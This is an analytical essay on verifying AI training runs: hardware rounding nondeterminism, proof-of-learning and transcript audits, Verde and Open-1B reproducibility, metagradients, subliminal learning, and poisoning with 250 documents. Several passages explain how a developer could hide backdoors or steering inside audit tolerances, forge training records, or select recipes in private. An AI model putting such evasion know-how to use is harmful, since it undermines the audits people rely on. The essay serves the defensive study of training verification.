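Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, splits each sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip's design and sometimes on timing.

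Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings. Runs repeated on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the three types produced different weights.

Even the random numbers can depend on the chip. Srivastava and colleagues drew numbers from the same seed on five GPU models, using the standard generator of PyTorch, a training library. The results agreed when they drew up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, an older GPU gave different numbers from the rest, and a second GPU diverged at 69,633. A commitment to a seed therefore has to name a generator whose output does not depend on the hardware.

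In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a bitwise reproducible one also gives the same result, down to the last bit, on different types of machine. Most training software offers only determinism, which lets a developer repeat its own run but is of little use to an auditor with different chips.

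### From one bit to a different network

Later training steps can magnify a tiny rounding difference. If each step widened the gap between two runs by 1 per cent, a gap of 10^(−10) would grow to 1 in about 2,300 steps.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured this growth in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They trained it twice with every source of randomness fixed, but in the second run they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 points after the second, and 10.42 points after the third. By the end of training, the accuracies were nearly equal again, at 90.0 and 90.1 per cent.

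Networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each of several sources of variation, holding everything else fixed, and counted how often two networks labeled the same test image differently.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Average disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
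| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the GPU software library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One weight, changed by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All sources of randomness together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The rounding differences in the third row come from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. In one test, they changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 per cent. Yet over a whole run they had about as much effect as changing the initial weights, and adding more sources of variation hardly increased the total effect. Any disturbance, however small, seems to be equivalent to drawing a new network from nearly the same distribution. If that is right, fixing the seed but not the arithmetic removes almost none of the uncertainty about which network the run will produce.

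The instability depends on depth. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, no test prediction changed, and the weights stayed close to the original's throughout training. With a single hidden layer, the instability returned. It also appeared in a small language model and on ImageNet, but it was weaker on handwritten digits, where a one-bit change produced about half as much disagreement as all sources combined.

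In other measurements, hardware noise had a smaller effect. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, fixed all seeds and found that noise from the hardware and software still changed many predictions, though fewer than new seeds did. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this noise produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.05 points, compared with 0.10 for the seeds. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the data order moved the final weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU did, and the outputs about 20 times as far. The length of training may explain part of this, since small differences need many steps to grow. When Jordan repeated the experiment of slightly changing one weight, using short CIFAR-10 runs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of predictions.

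As with seeds, much of the effect does not show up in average accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces and found that accuracy varied most for men and older people, because few images in those groups had the label the network had to detect.

The experiments on small language models in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) use a single documented random generator for each run. But repeated runs on a GPU still differ by up to about 0.02 in loss, and rounding can determine whether an unstable run stalls.

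### Selecting from the noise and aiming it

A developer who changes one bit early in training cannot predict how the finished network will answer a particular question without training it. The developer can therefore use hardware noise to influence the network only in the way a search over seeds would, with the same limit of log2 N bits for N runs.

A seed drawn publicly after the commitment limits the developer to one network only if training with that seed always gives the same result. On hardware that rounds differently each time, the developer can run the committed code with that seed 1,000 times, obtain 1,000 different networks and publish the one it prefers. It can also rerun only the later part of training from a saved copy. Summers and Dinneen found that the final networks varied almost as much when the noise began after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when it began at the start,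 so repeating only the last 90 per cent of a run gives the developer nearly as wide a choice of networks.

A developer trying to use rounding errors to push the weights towards a chosen behaviour would need many errors in the same direction, because a single one is too small. Rounding to 32 bits changes a number by at most about 6 × 10^(−8) of its size. Over 100,000 steps, errors of that size would typically shift a weight by 0.002 per cent if their directions were random, but could shift it by 0.6 per cent if they all pointed the same way and training did not undo the drift. Rounding on ordinary hardware is unlikely to favour the developer's chosen direction, so the developer would have to alter the arithmetic on purpose. An auditor would notice only if the resulting difference were larger than the audit allows.

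### What a tolerance lets through

An auditor who cannot reproduce weights exactly has to accept weights that are close enough. Under a common rule, the auditor starts from one checkpoint (a saved version of the network), repeats the training up to the next, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's. The auditor then divides that distance by the average distance of the two results from the first checkpoint, and accepts that segment of training if the ratio is below a limit.

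The limit must be loose enough for honest developers to pass, so a dishonest developer can make any change up to that length. Length is a poor measure of a change's effect because a network has so many weights. Suppose rounding noise moves a network with 124 million weights a distance of 1 in a random direction. Along any one direction chosen in advance, the typical movement is only 1/√124,000,000, or about 1/11,000. A dishonest developer can move the full distance of 1 along that direction and pass the same test. Real rounding noise is stronger in some directions than others, so the exact ratio will differ, but a deliberate change can still have far more effect than noise of the same length.

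The deviations can also accumulate. Because the auditor restarts each segment from the developer's own checkpoint, a developer who stays just within the limit in each of 18 segments can move the weights nearly 18 times the limit in the chosen direction. Later segments may pull the weights back somewhat, but the test does not guarantee this.

Small changes to a network's weights can have large effects on its behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues, for instance, planted backdoors in finished weights, hidden under random noise. Such a change would pass an audit if it were smaller than the difference the auditor allows, so repeating the run exactly is worth considerable effort.

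### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

The first practical checks allowed small differences between the original training run and the repeated one. Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a network. The developer saves checkpoints during training, together with the data order and settings. A verifier repeats a few segments, chiefly those where the weights moved furthest. The method assumes that a forger wants to use less computing power than the original training took, but a developer hiding covert steering has already completed one run and may be willing to do another.

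Later researchers found several ways to forge such records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) groups the main ones into two types. In the first, the forger chooses starting weights close to the finished network's and passes them off as random. Statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. In the second, the forger constructs or reorders training examples so that their gradients push the weights towards those of the desired network. Shumailov's group had shown that reordering alone can imitate other gradients. Srivastava and colleagues point out that forgers can also exploit the allowance for hardware noise.

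### A transcript with spot checks

Choi and colleagues try to close these gaps with a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Their verifier is an auditor whom the developer trusts with all of this material.

Their first safeguard removes the free choice of initial weights and data order. The developer hashes every training example and computes the seed from those hashes and one further number r:

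seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

Public generators then turn the seed into the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example gives a completely different seed, so a developer can't design examples for particular points in training without changing when the network will see them. As far as anyone knows, this stops both types of forgery, though Choi and colleagues acknowledge that somebody might one day construct examples that push almost any network in the same direction.

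However, the developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. If it ran out of values for r, it could add a space to one document and start again. So although the formula prevents the developer from designing the order, the developer can still select among runs. Replacing r with a public random number, drawn after the developer has committed to the data, would prevent this selection.

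The second safeguard checks whether the developer trained on the data it claims. A network fits recently seen examples slightly better than comparable unseen ones. For an example d, the verifier computes

memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, the memorization is 0.2. The memorization should jump at the first checkpoint after the network trained on d, then slowly decline. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 124 million weights that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

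The test takes little compute because the verifier only runs the network and does not train it. Testing 1 per cent of the examples adds about 1.3 per cent to the compute used in the original run. The method detected simulated forgeries in which the developer had joined two separate runs, because the second network showed no trace of the earlier data. It also detected invented checkpoints that lay on a straight line between two real ones, and segments where the developer had secretly left out some of the data.

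Secretly added data are harder to detect, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. The verifier has to retrain a segment and check whether the resulting weights are too far from those in the transcript. In one experiment, this detected an added 5 per cent of computer code in a single segment. If a tenth of the segments contain secret data, retraining 20 random ones has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, but the chance falls to 2 per cent if only one segment in 1,000 does. The weights usually move further in a segment with extra data, which helps the verifier choose which segments to retrain, but the developer can hide this by leaving out an equal amount of the declared data.

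Choi and colleagues state that their method misses small additions of data and small changes to the weights, and that either could introduce a backdoor. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the network produces much of its own training data during the run. They present it as a starting point. It suits a regulator who wants to know roughly what went into a network, but it can't rule out the small, targeted changes that matter most for covert steering.

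Developers may also refuse to hand over a transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, describes the final weights as an almost deterministic result of the settings and the data sequence. Under the proposal, the verifier repeats only selected segments of the run. The paper assumes that developers will keep their data and weights secret, so it discusses ways to run the checks without direct access to them.

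### Full repetition with recorded roundings

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance by making two different GPUs produce identical weights. The developer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. The two GPUs' 64-bit results differ mostly in their last digits, so the rounding usually removes the differences.

Rounding fails to remove the difference between GPUs when a result lies almost midway between two 32-bit numbers. As a decimal example, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. To prevent this, the developer records which way it rounded each value near such a midpoint, and the auditor follows the record where its own rounding would go the other way.

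They tested the method on ResNet-50, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Shakespeare. For every pairing of the three GPU types, the auditor got exactly the developer's weights. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. For ResNet-50, the compressed record takes up about 96 megabytes per training step, or about 7.5 terabytes over the full run of 78,200 steps. Almost all of it goes unused, because the auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step.

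A dishonest developer can put false entries in the record. Srivastava and colleagues consider a developer who knows which GPU the auditor will use and finds n places where either rounding would pass, which gives a choice of 2^n networks. They argue that the developer can only select among these, not plant an arbitrary backdoor, because each results from the agreed data and settings. They also regard the choice as limited because corrections are so rare.

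Over a whole run, however, 25 corrections per step add up to about two million. The developer will never run out of variants and is limited only by how many it can train. Srivastava and colleagues add that a client who would accept any random data order has little reason to object to these smaller variations. That is reasonable for a client buying a training service, but less so for a commitment to a public seed, which is meant to leave the developer no variants to choose from.

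The auditor also needs to limit what the record can change. In the correction step Srivastava and colleagues describe, the auditor follows any recorded rounding direction that conflicts with its own. It should do so only if its own value lies close to a rounding boundary, and otherwise reject the run. Coarser rounding could remove the need for a record. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 27 bits, the auditor needed no corrections in either task, and rounding to 26 bits did not reduce accuracy, though it made training slower. A commitment could specify such rounding and allow no corrections, but an honest run might then occasionally fail the check.

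### Finding the first false step

If the auditor's weights differ from the developer's, a third party has to decide who is wrong. Repeating the entire run would be expensive, so Srivastava and colleagues use a binary search. Each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints and combining the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare their trees level by level from the top until they find the last checkpoint on which they agree. The third party then only has to repeat the training from that checkpoint to the next. A developer who refuses to supply a hash fails the audit.

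Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, reduce the judge's work further. They consider a client who pays several companies to carry out the same training run, with a referee who has little computing power:

1. Each company reports the hash of its finished network. If all the hashes agree, there is no dispute.
2. If two differ, both companies send the hashes of their saved checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval where they diverge.
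3. Both repeat that interval with more frequent checkpoints, until the dispute concerns one training step.
4. Both list every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs.
5. The referee checks that entry, which may mean repeating a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, each company has to repeat only about 5 per cent of the run in a dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power used to run the network.

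The procedure finds the correct result if at least one company is honest. It works by settling disputes, so it can't detect a false result that all the companies agree on. For a public commitment, the developer is one of the companies, and someone independent must pay for at least one other complete run, which few organizations could afford for the largest models.

Arun's group also wrote RepOps, a library that performs every sum in a fixed order on all supported chips, so it needs no record of roundings. Training a Llama language model with about a billion weights took 67 per cent longer with RepOps than with ordinary software on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 per cent longer on an older, smaller GPU. At the time, the library ran on only one GPU per machine, in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas developers train large models on thousands of GPUs and often in 16 bits or fewer.

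### Exact training on many machines

Determinism slows training less than it did in 2022, when Zhuang and colleagues found that it could make training up to 746 per cent slower, depending on the network and the GPU. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard practice in industry, because engineers need repeatable runs to trace faults. In its measurements, a deterministic version of attention, a central operation in language models, can still reduce speed by up to 37.9 per cent. Rescheduling the work made the gradient calculation, the slower half of that operation, up to 1.28 times as fast.

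According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a GPU programming paper that surveys such fixes, DeepSeek made the entire training system for its frontier model DeepSeek-V4 deterministic, with results that do not change with batch size. This would allow DeepSeek to repeat its own run exactly, but an outsider may need the same hardware and software to do so. The same paper notes that PyTorch guarantees its deterministic mode only for one release on one platform.

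Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the network generates answers, a program scores them, and the next training steps depend on the scores. A rounding difference that changes one word of an answer changes the training data from then on. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most such differences to batch size. The software processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which numbers are added, so the same question can get a different answer when the server is busy. The company fixed this and, with the slime project, carried out fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses differences that arise when the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them split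 the network among different numbers of GPUs. Its method makes their results match bit for bit. With such methods, an auditor could regenerate the answers instead of trusting the developer's copy.

The most complete scheme so far is the one used for Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that Gensyn, the company behind Verde, released in 2026. Donaghy and colleagues designed it to let anyone repeat any training step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the published result, even though the original run used many GPUs. They say this works on NVIDIA GPUs, common processors and Apple chips.

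The library had to settle every detail that varies between chips. Some chips round a × b + c once and others twice, so the library always rounds twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library does this on every chip. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the number does not depend on how a chip divides its work. When many GPUs combine their gradients, they add them in a fixed order that a single machine can repeat.

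The seed determines the data order: which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. The code then joins the documents and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens before distributing them among the GPUs, so adding or losing machines doesn't change the sequence. The file order also depends on a hash of each source's name, so a commitment has to fix those names before anyone knows the seed.

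Gensyn has published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can reach any step by starting from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeating at most 100 steps. No single ordinary machine could repeat the entire run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Their description of the system comes from Gensyn itself, and independent audits would make it considerably more credible.

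A shared audit has to cover every step, because a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor. If volunteers picked steps at random and made as many checks in total as there are steps, about 37 per cent of the steps would go unchecked. Assigning the steps avoids these gaps. Some volunteers may be careless or work for the developer. If one in ten is unreliable and three check each step independently, about one step in 1,000 has only unreliable auditors, which leaves about 100 steps in a run of 100,000 where a false result could pass. The assignments should be drawn using public randomness after the developer has published all the hashes, so that the developer can't know which steps are safe to falsify.

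An exact check also prevents the developer from choosing among runs that differ only through hardware noise. Once the commitment fixes all the arithmetic, a second run with the same seed gives the same network. The check would also expose any batches the developer skipped without a committed rule or a log entry.

### Proofs without repetition

All these methods require somebody to repeat at least part of the training, and usually to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The developer publishes hashes of the data and initial weights and expresses the training step as a very large system of equations. A program generates a proof that the developer knows numbers that satisfy the equations and match the hashes. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning the numbers.

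The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to generate. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented a system that proved a training step for a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11, with 10 million weights. Srivastava and colleagues, comparing that system with their own method, report that one step on 16 images took 22 minutes, although Arun and colleagues give the time as about 15. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes. At 22 minutes per step, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 48 days, and 100 passes would take 13 years.

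Arun and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they cover. Proofs may be practical for small components or a few critical steps, but nobody could produce one for the entire training of a large language model. The proof systems also tend to replace some of the network's functions with approximations, which can reduce accuracy. A developer would have to commit to these approximations as part of the recipe.

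Another method takes less computation but requires the auditor to trust the chip manufacturer's hardware. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can run code in a protected area and sign a record of what they ran. Training in this mode is somewhat slower. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

### A perfect match

If auditors repeat every step of a run and get exactly the published weights, they know that the committed data, code, seed and arithmetic produce this network.

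Auditors still do not know why the developer chose those inputs. Every audit would also succeed if the developer had picked the seed in a private search, tampered with the random numbers before committing to them, or written a data filter to produce a particular bias. Exact arithmetic makes a private search more reliable, because the developer can be sure that the official run will reproduce the network it selected.

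## Looking for choices made before the commitment was published

Even if the seed comes from a later public draw and auditors repeat every step of the run, a developer may have picked the data and code because private trials had shown what kind of network they tend to produce. Auditors would see one recipe with a reason for every setting, but not the ones the developer tried and dropped.

### A million ways to choose a constant

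Cryptographers face the same problem with the constants in their standards. Much encrypted internet traffic relies on an elliptic curve, an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, whose coefficients a and b come from a public standard. If the people who write the standard secretly know how to break a small share of all curves, they can search for a curve they can break and standardise it. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) worked out how far such a search could get in *How to manipulate curve standards*. They wrote the paper as satirical advice to a saboteur and do not claim that anyone sabotaged a real standard.

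Standards bodies had tried two safeguards. NIST, the American standards institute, published a seed for each of its curves and computed the curve's coefficients by hashing the seed. Whoever chooses the seed can still try many until one produces a curve with the property they want. Bernstein and colleagues used 41 graphics chips to find, in less than seven hours, a seed whose curve had a property shared by only one curve in four billion. A German consortium called Brainpool replaced the seeds with digits of π and e, which nobody can choose. Cryptographers call such values nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers.

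But somebody still has to choose how to turn the digits of e into a curve. Bernstein and colleagues decided in advance on a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, the string BADA55 somewhere in the coefficient a, which about one procedure in 136,000 would produce by chance. They then listed procedures that a standards body could easily defend:

| Choice | Options they counted | Bits |
|---|---|---|
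| Starting number, such as π, e, √2 or cos 1, or its reciprocal | almost 34 | 5.1 |
| Hash function | 10 | 3.3 |
| Way of taking digits from the number | about 3 | 1.6 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 | 3.2 |
| Length and byte order of the input | 12 | 3.6 |
| Way of getting two coefficients from the hash | 8 | 3.0 |
| All combinations | about a million | about 20 |

Quite a few of the million procedures produced a curve containing the string. The example they present starts from cos 1 and justifies each departure from Brainpool, such as a newer hash function, as an improvement. They estimate that a designer who may also vary the type of curve and the prime behind it has more than 2^30 procedures, or about a billion, to choose from. In their experience, people who see a single procedure notice only a few of its open choices and can't believe that a million alternatives exist.

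### Counting plausible training recipes

A training recipe has more open choices than a curve. The numbers of options below are illustrative and, if anything, low:

| Choice | Plausible options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 8 | 3 |
| Length of the warm-up and shape of the later decline | 16 | 4 |
| Batch size | 4 | 2 |
| Weight decay | 4 | 2 |
| Number of tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary | 8 | 3 |
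| Text from which the developer builds the tokenizer | 4 | 2 |
| Threshold of the quality filter | 16 | 4 |
| Rule for removing near-duplicates | 8 | 3 |
| Amounts of five data sources relative to a sixth, at four levels each | 1,024 | 10 |
| All combinations | 8.6 billion | 33 |

An auditor would have no reason to object to any one of these settings, so the developer could defend any of the 8.6 billion (2^33) recipes, but it couldn't try them all. The search for the Brainpool-style curves also covered about 2^33 candidates, but checking a curve for a string takes almost no time. Training 2^33 networks would take one chip about 8,000 years at 30 seconds each, the time Picard's small classifier needed. A developer who can run only 1,000 trials gets at most 10 of the 33 bits, the same as from a search over 1,000 seeds.

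If the developer searches by blind trial and error, the number of trials therefore matters more than the number of defensible recipes. This changes if the developer can calculate which adjustments to a recipe would move the network towards the desired behaviour.

### Gradients through the whole training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made this calculation practical for fairly large networks. A metagradient is the gradient of some quantity measured on the finished network with respect to choices made before training. For a run of one step, it is easy to write down. If example i has weight z_i in the loss and gradient g_i, the step changes the network's weights by −η·Σ z_i·g_i. A quantity φ measured on the trained network then changes with z_i at the rate

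−η·(∇φ · g_i)

A single calculation therefore shows, for every example in the dataset, whether giving it more weight would raise or lower φ. In a longer training run, the calculation has to work backwards through every step.

A developer who runs an ordinary trial learns how one recipe turned out. A metagradient also gives a direction in which to adjust every training example, and one experiment had 270,679 of them. The limit of log2 N bits for N trials assumes that the developer learns only the outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a developer who uses metagradients.

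Engstrom and colleagues mostly used the method to improve networks. In DataComp, a competition for image-and-text models, the organisers fix the training code and a pool of internet data, and entrants choose only which of the data to use. At the smallest of the competition's four scales, data chosen with metagradients beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten unselected data. The gains were smaller for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model with two billion weights. Training on selected examples instead of all the data raised accuracy from 41.2 to 42.5 per cent on a test of general knowledge and from 35.2 to 36.7 per cent on a test of reasoning, though there were some signs of overfitting to the few target questions.

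They also used the method to lower a network's accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent by altering 1,000 of its 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10. The best earlier attack had lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same conditions.

All these experiments targeted average performance. The method works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, so a developer could in principle target a model's answers to a few sensitive questions, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this. Metagradients of standard recipes were often infinite or useless, so the researchers first had to modify the recipes, for example by scaling down the output of the last layer. Each metagradient takes several times as much computation as a training run, and the developer has to compute them one after another. The method also needs training that repeats exactly, so software that makes runs repeatable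 for auditors also makes metagradients easier to compute.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Inspecting the training data may not reveal that someone chose them to steer the model. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

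*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* summarises the original explanation, in which training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's if both started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent weights, so a shared start seemed necessary.

Under that condition, public randomness would protect well when a developer trains from scratch, because nobody can prepare a teacher with the same initial weights before the seed exists. It would not protect fine-tuning, because the student starts from a finished model the developer already had.

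The later evidence conflicts. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it named them in 50 per cent when tested with the system prompt from its fine-tuning, and in 13 per cent without a system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

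*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, which appeared four months later, reports the opposite on two points. It found transfer between models that did not share initial weights, data order, training text, size or architecture, and also in a small Pythia model when all its weights were trained. The earlier study tested chat models, while this one tested base models, which have had no training as assistants. Some of the later experiments also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain far more information than a sampled number. These differences may explain part of the conflict, but for now it would be unwise to rely on a new seed to stop such traits from transferring.

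Nief and colleagues also report that the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. A developer could therefore generate several synthetic datasets, test each on a trial model, and commit to the one it prefers. Drawing the training seed publicly afterward would not undo that choice. A commitment should cover the program and the teacher model that generate synthetic text, and the seed for generating it should also come from a public draw.

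### Two hundred and fifty documents

A small amount of planted data may be enough to influence a network. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and scattered a few planted documents at random through the training text. They wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

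The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same pattern held in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and with one added during fine-tuning that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

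Such a backdoor is a crude behaviour, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could produce a slight bias in probability estimates. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The result still matters for commitments because someone other than the developer could plant the documents. Much training text comes from public web pages that outsiders can edit, and the developer may hash the planted documents with everything else and honestly commit to them.

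### What a seed drawn afterwards removes

A public seed removes any advantage the developer gained from lucky trial runs, but it leaves tendencies that come from the recipe itself. With the BERT recipe of McCoy and colleagues, a developer who wanted the failure on passive sentences could accept any seed, but one who wanted a good score on sentences with subject and object swapped would need to choose the seed.

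If the effects of recipe and seed are independent and normally distributed, the share of a selected leaning that remains on average under a new seed is

variance between recipes / (variance between recipes + variance between seeds)

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 recipes once each and keeps the one with the lowest harm estimate for some product. If recipes and seeds cause equal variation, the chosen trial's estimate will be about 4.6 seed standard deviations below average, and half of that reduction will remain, on average, in the official run. If the standard deviation between recipes is only a third of that between seeds, a tenth of the chosen trial's reduction will remain on average, or about 0.3 seed standard deviations.

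In the second case, the developer would do better to try 100 recipes with ten seeds each. This takes the same compute but separates the recipe's effect from luck, and it raises the expected remaining shift to about 0.6. Because the public seed makes single trials unreliable, a careful developer will look for recipes that give the wanted leaning on average.

The deliberate changes to data described above were robust in this way. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network for every step of their attack on CIFAR-10, each with fresh initial weights and a fresh shuffle, so the altered images could not depend on one lucky run. The images also worked on an ordinary training recipe they were not designed for, lowering its accuracy from 92.8 to 82.6 per cent. Souly and colleagues trained every configuration with three seeds, and 250 documents were enough each time. Drawing a seed after the commitment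 would probably not have stopped either attack.

### What the Scientist AI argument excludes

In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues exclude this problem from their guarantees. They note that someone could engineer the target of training by designing the explicit prior or arranging the collection of data so that the correct posterior itself leads to harmful outcomes. For their safety argument, they assume that nobody has done either, and that the prior and dataset serve only as a basis for forming accurate beliefs.

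This exclusion matters because the theorem on dangerous predictors measures danger by the posterior. If someone has skewed the posterior, a network that perfectly matches it counts as a success, and the theorem's limit can hold even when the guardrail fails to prevent harm.

Bengio and colleagues are not more worried because they believe it would be difficult to select data to cause a particular effect, especially after contextualisation, and very unlikely to happen by accident. Contextualisation is the step in their design that labels every record as either a verified fact or somebody's claim. For example, a web page that calls a chemical harmless enters the dataset as "this page stated that the chemical is harmless". The predictor then has to infer whether the statement is true, and one possible explanation for it is that the page's author lied.

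This should work well against planted falsehoods. It might also weaken the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, because a predictor could learn that certain web pages contain gibberish after a certain phrase without producing gibberish itself. But nobody has tested this, and the paper sets out requirements for contextualisation without giving an algorithm.

Leaving out true records is harder to counter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records of a product in use report harm, so the estimated risk is 2 per cent. If the developer deletes 16 of those reports, the estimate from the remaining 984 records falls to about 0.4 per cent. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.5 per cent would then let the product through, although every remaining record is true and correctly labelled. The formal model includes variables that represent which records the collectors selected, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner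 could suspect that reports were missing. But it would need some evidence of the gap, and the developer can delete that too.

Contextualisation, which Bengio and colleagues describe as automated, could also open a new channel for passing traits to the predictor. If a language model does the rewriting, every record becomes model-generated text, the kind of data that passes on traits in subliminal learning. Bengio and colleagues do not want to start the predictor from an existing language model, so it would share no starting weights with a teacher. Whether traits could still pass to it depends on which of the two conflicting studies is right.

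The explicit prior favours theories with short descriptions, so its designer can influence it by choosing the description language. This choice matters most where data are scarce, because plentiful data would soon outweigh a difference of a few bits. A designer who tries many reasonable languages in private has the same freedom as one who tries many procedures for turning e into a curve.

The claim about accidents seems sound for the harms the theorem covers, which need many errors that fit together. The claim that deliberate selection is difficult has less support. Attacks using metagradients and planted documents both worked on ordinary networks with modest resources. However, the Scientist AI would be trained differently, and these attacks aimed at simpler effects than the large coordinated harms in the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover a bias about a single product, which needs much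 less coordination.

### Registering trials and accounting for compute

One remedy is for the developer to make its trial runs public by sending an outside party a hash of the recipe and a note of the run's purpose before each one. When the final commitment appears, auditors could count the trials and see which settings changed and when.

The number of trial runs can mislead on its own. Engstrom and colleagues needed only 50 metagradient steps to find a learning-rate schedule as good as the best of more than 1,000 from an ordinary search. A register should therefore also record what the developer measured or calculated in each run. If a trial tested harm estimates for one company's products, auditors would want to know why. A register would still miss trials the developer never reports, such as those run on rented machines, and lessons from earlier projects or other people's publications.

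Compute accounts could expose some unreported trials. The developer would list all the chips it controls and match their running time to registered runs. This works for large trials but not for small ones, because training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. A network with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs about a ten-thousandth of the full model's compute. If the accounts are accurate to within 1 per cent of the final run's compute, about 100 such trials could go undetected.

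Small trials are useful to a developer only if their results carry over to the large model. They did carry over for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, since the same number of documents worked at every model size. Their smallest model, at its standard amount of text, would have taken about 1/470 as much compute to train as the largest. Nobody knows how well small networks predict subtle leanings in large ones.

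### Recipes from outside and defaults from the past

An outside party could set the recipe, so that the developer has no settings to tune. DataComp fixes the training code and the pool of data, but the choice of data from that pool still made a large difference to the finished models. The outside party would therefore have to fix the filters and the mixture too, which would give it the freedom to steer the model that the developer had before. In the case of elliptic curves, suspicion fell on the outside party, because users received their constants from a standards body.

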